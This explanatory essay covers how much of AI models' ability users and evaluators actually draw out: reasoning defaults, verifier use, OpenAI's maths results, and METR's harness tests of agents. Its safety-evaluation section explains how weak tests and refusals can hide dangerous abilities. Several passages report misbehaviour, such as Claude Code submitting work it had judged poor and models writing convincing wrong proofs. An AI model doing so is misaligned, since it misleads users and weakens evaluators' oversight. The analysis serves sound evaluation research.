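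In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switch to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their questions went to GPT-5.2 Instant by default, though they could still select a reasoning model manually. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience, but The Decoder points out that reasoning models also cost the company more to run. In May 2026, OpenAI began making GPT-5.5 Instant the default for all ChatGPT users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

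A headline score may come from a different model than the one most people use. GPT-5.5 proved 670 of 672 PutnamBench problems in a Lean harness, but that is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 Instant can answer a homework question.

Altman's figures are from 2025, and habits may have changed since. By the end of that year, businesses, at least, had increased their use of reasoning tokens 320-fold over 12 months, according to OpenAI figures reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Just Revealed Who's Actually Winning at AI*. That rise started from close to zero, because reasoning models had existed for only about 16 months.

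OpenAI calls the gap between what models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang". Its January 2026 report, *Ending the Capability Overhang*, counts the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT uses on each person's questions. The typical power user consumes seven times as many as the typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some consume three times as many per person as others, according to OpenAI.

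The sevenfold figure is weaker evidence of an elicitation gap than it looks. OpenAI explains that a model typically reasons for longer when the question is harder, so power users may just be asking harder questions. Someone who wants a recipe loses little by getting a quick answer. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the report equates more reasoning with more productivity, and that OpenAI would be the main beneficiary of heavier use. To measure the gap properly, OpenAI would have to give both groups' questions to the same model at both levels of effort and compare the answers.

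Tool use is also uneven. OpenAI compared the top 10% of its business customers by usage each month with typical ones. The heavy-use firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user, up from 2.6 times in January 2026. Even at these firms, only 21% of active users used OpenAI's add-ons, called Plugins, in a given week, compared with 9% at typical firms.

### Do models use the checks they are given?

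A model can also neglect its tools. To test this, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, in *When Tools Lie* (October 2026), gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 a calculator and 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory. In half the runs, a hidden program was set to replace one tool result with a plausible false one. For example, a solver for x² − 11x + 24 = 0 returned the root 8 but not the root 3.

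The models worked under four sets of rules:

- In the first, they had tools but no special instruction to check anything.
- In the second, the harness stopped the first answer, told the model to check its reasoning and its use of tools, and made it submit again.
- In the third, the model could ask a fresh copy of itself to review a result.
- In the fourth, it could call a verifier that tested a result by a different method, such as substituting a root back into the equation.

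The table gives the share of correct final answers in runs where the model received a false result.

| Rule | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Compulsory second look | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional verifier | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

Across both models and both optional rules, accuracy was 81%, hardly better than with no special check. The models called the reviewer or verifier in only 26 of 109 runs, and were right in 25 of them. They often checked in other ways, such as repeating the calculation. Overall, they were right in 76 of the 78 runs with any kind of check, and in 12 of the 31 runs without one.

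The experiment can't show whether the optional verifiers would have done as well as the compulsory second look if the models had always called them. A model may call a verifier mainly when a result already looks odd, which would make the verifier seem more effective than it is. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi acknowledge that the fair test would force the model to use each verifier every time.

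The compulsory rule was also tested under easy conditions. The hidden program corrupted at most one tool result per run, so a model that repeated the call got the true value. In 11 of the 55 compulsory runs, the model repeated the call, and it may have recovered that way without noticing any error. The problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool. The gain over no special check could be due to chance for Sonnet 5, but that is unlikely for Haiku 4.5.

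The result is compatible with the 2023 experiments, in which asking a model to reconsider made its answers worse, because those models could consult only their own reasoning. Here the model could get new information by running the calculation again. Reconsidering did little harm when the tools worked properly, since each model wrongly challenged a correct result in one run out of 31 and still gave the right final answer in every run that the researchers could grade.

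When the tools reported results accurately, every rule gave an accuracy of at least 96%, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure what ordinary users lose. It is evidence only that adding a verifier to a harness may achieve little if the model decides when to call it. A harness that runs Lean on every draft avoids this problem.

### Can a plain prompt be enough?

OpenAI's October 2026 release, with results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, is the best evidence that elaborate prompting is unnecessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, and Dent (2026) gives the same account in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues add that the average computing time rules out swarms of 10,000 agents like the one OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes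 problem.

Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, the kind of result a program could find by luck from trying candidates. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that the same is true for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions was still open.

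The most famous result in the release is a poor example of what a plain prompt can do. It is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI lists this proof and a special case of the Hodge conjecture as the two results that did not follow the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer from this that the zeta function proof needed far more computing than usual.

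A single prompt is also not the same as a single attempt. It describes what the person typed, and the agent may have written and discarded many drafts before it answered. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asks whether the model wrote each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or went back and forth with Lean until a proof passed. This is the right question, because the second procedure would be a harness with a formal checker under another name. (Marcus also complains that the failure rate is unknown, but the figure of about 4,000 attempted problems gives at least a rough one.)

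The available evidence suggests that proofs were often formalized in Lean only after they were found. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations as it obtains them, so the search on the problems still awaiting formalization cannot have ended because Lean accepted a proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about an earlier release in August, states that an internal version of Astra found the arguments before formalizing them. The model may still have checked its drafts in ordinary language or used other tools.

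The prompt was ordinary and took no special skill to send, but the thinking time was much longer than in ordinary use. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's expensive subscription. A determined subscriber could wait that long, but a free user with an Instant model gets nothing similar.

The model was not ordinary either, because OpenAI had not released it. No prompt or harness gives the public access to an unreleased model, so this difference is a release gap, not an elicitation gap. The month before, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models. Constantin quotes its warning that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system". The group also asked for the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, which would let outsiders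 tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the effort put into it.

Other record results used budgets that few people would spend on a question. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to have Claude Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography, and that the prompts included an instruction not to settle for "low hanging fruit". OpenAI reported a token cost of roughly $2,000 for its August results. Willison reads this as the cost of each of the ten problems, but OpenAI's wording could also mean the total for all ten, or about $200 each. A university department could use the method on a whole list of questions at $200 a problem, but would have to choose among them at $2,000.

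### What can a weak test miss?

Evaluators test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, before deciding what safeguards the models need. They need to know what a patient and well-funded person could get out of a model, so an average user's experience is the wrong guide.

Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task on 1% of its attempts. An evaluator who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who can tell when an attempt has worked and makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Many attacks on software can be checked this way, because the attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

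The laboratories' written safety frameworks address this problem. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy directed testers to consider the harnesses, further training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It also called for tests on versions of the model without safety training, because a refusal can hide an ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly called for the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Testers following either policy may still miss the best method, and a better harness may appear months after the tests end.

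METR faces this problem from outside the companies. It measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of tasks the model completes at a given success rate. A poor harness would shorten the measured horizon and make the model look safer than it is. METR's researchers had often heard the objection that commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, which companies have spent years improving, must get better results from a model than METR's own simple harness does.

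In a comparison published in February, METR (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex against two of its own harnesses, and neither product came out clearly ahead. One harness, ReAct, is a plain loop like the one in OEIS Open. The other, Triframe, is more complicated. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with the same model in Codex. The token budget was the same within each pair, at 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5.

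To judge the role of chance, METR randomly resampled its data many times and recalculated the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A bigger token budget does not help every model in every harness. Claude Code's results were still improving as it approached the token limit, so a tight budget could have hidden an advantage. METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and its time horizon barely changed.

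The transcripts suggest that the commercial products did no better because their makers designed them for a person who watches and steps in. Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. In one run, Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries, it wasted most of them on a script that did not print the results.

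This comparison is reassuring about METR's measurements but has limits. METR used whichever of its harnesses seemed to suit each model better, which gave its own software a small advantage. It tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might work better in Codex, although METR doubted that the change would double the horizon. Both models are now old. More importantly, all four harnesses are general-purpose, so their agreement is little evidence about a harness built for one kind of task. On formalization, AIProver's specialized harness and model nearly doubled Claude Opus 5's score.

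METR also relies on the companies for information. Its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was based partly on the model's written reasoning and on what OpenAI told it about expected capabilities, elicitation, and the tools and access the model could have. The written reasoning can help show whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because something in the set-up broke. But an outside evaluator cannot easily confirm a company's claim that it found no better way to use the model. METR also extrapolated the time horizon aggressively over the following six months, which leaves some room for abilities that emerge after the test.

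Epoch AI's mathematics tests, like safety tests, may understate what models can do. In July 2026, its harness for FrontierMath: Open Problems gave each model Python, a command line, web search and a million output tokens, with four runs per problem. Epoch said it also hoped to try techniques from recent high-profile discoveries. Until someone does, a failure on the test shows what the model did with that set-up, which may be less than it could do.

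### Do the best scores promise too much?

There is a good argument that counting any success among thousands of attempts overstates what a model can do for its users. If nobody can recognize the successful attempt, the user doesn't benefit from most of that ability. For example, a user of Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have got 41% of the MATH problems right, not 98%, so the lower figure is the fairer one.

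The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's 372 results. Suppose someone gave the same model 4,000 similar problems with no formal checker. If it reported failure on every problem it could not solve, the person could rely on every answer it gave. If it instead wrote a convincing but wrong proof for half of its 3,628 failures, only about one answer in six would be correct, and finding the correct ones would take a lot of expert time. In both cases the model would have solved 9% of the problems. OpenAI's published papers have already taken up some expert time. Besides the three it withdrew, 14 had needed repairs by 10 October.

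Even a laboratory can misjudge its own model's work. In February 2026, OpenAI had a model attempt the ten research problems in the first round of First Proof, with some prompting by its staff along the way. OpenAI (2026) reports that it first believed its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still thought at least five of the ten proofs had a high chance of being right. A user working alone with the same proofs would not have had the outside review that led OpenAI to change its assessment.

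A capability score can also hide unreliability that matters to users. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each model. The 50% figure gets more attention, but the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. That failure rate is acceptable for a programmer with a thorough test suite, who can discard the failures and run the model again. The model is much less useful to someone who has asked for a summary of a contract and can check it only by reading the contract.
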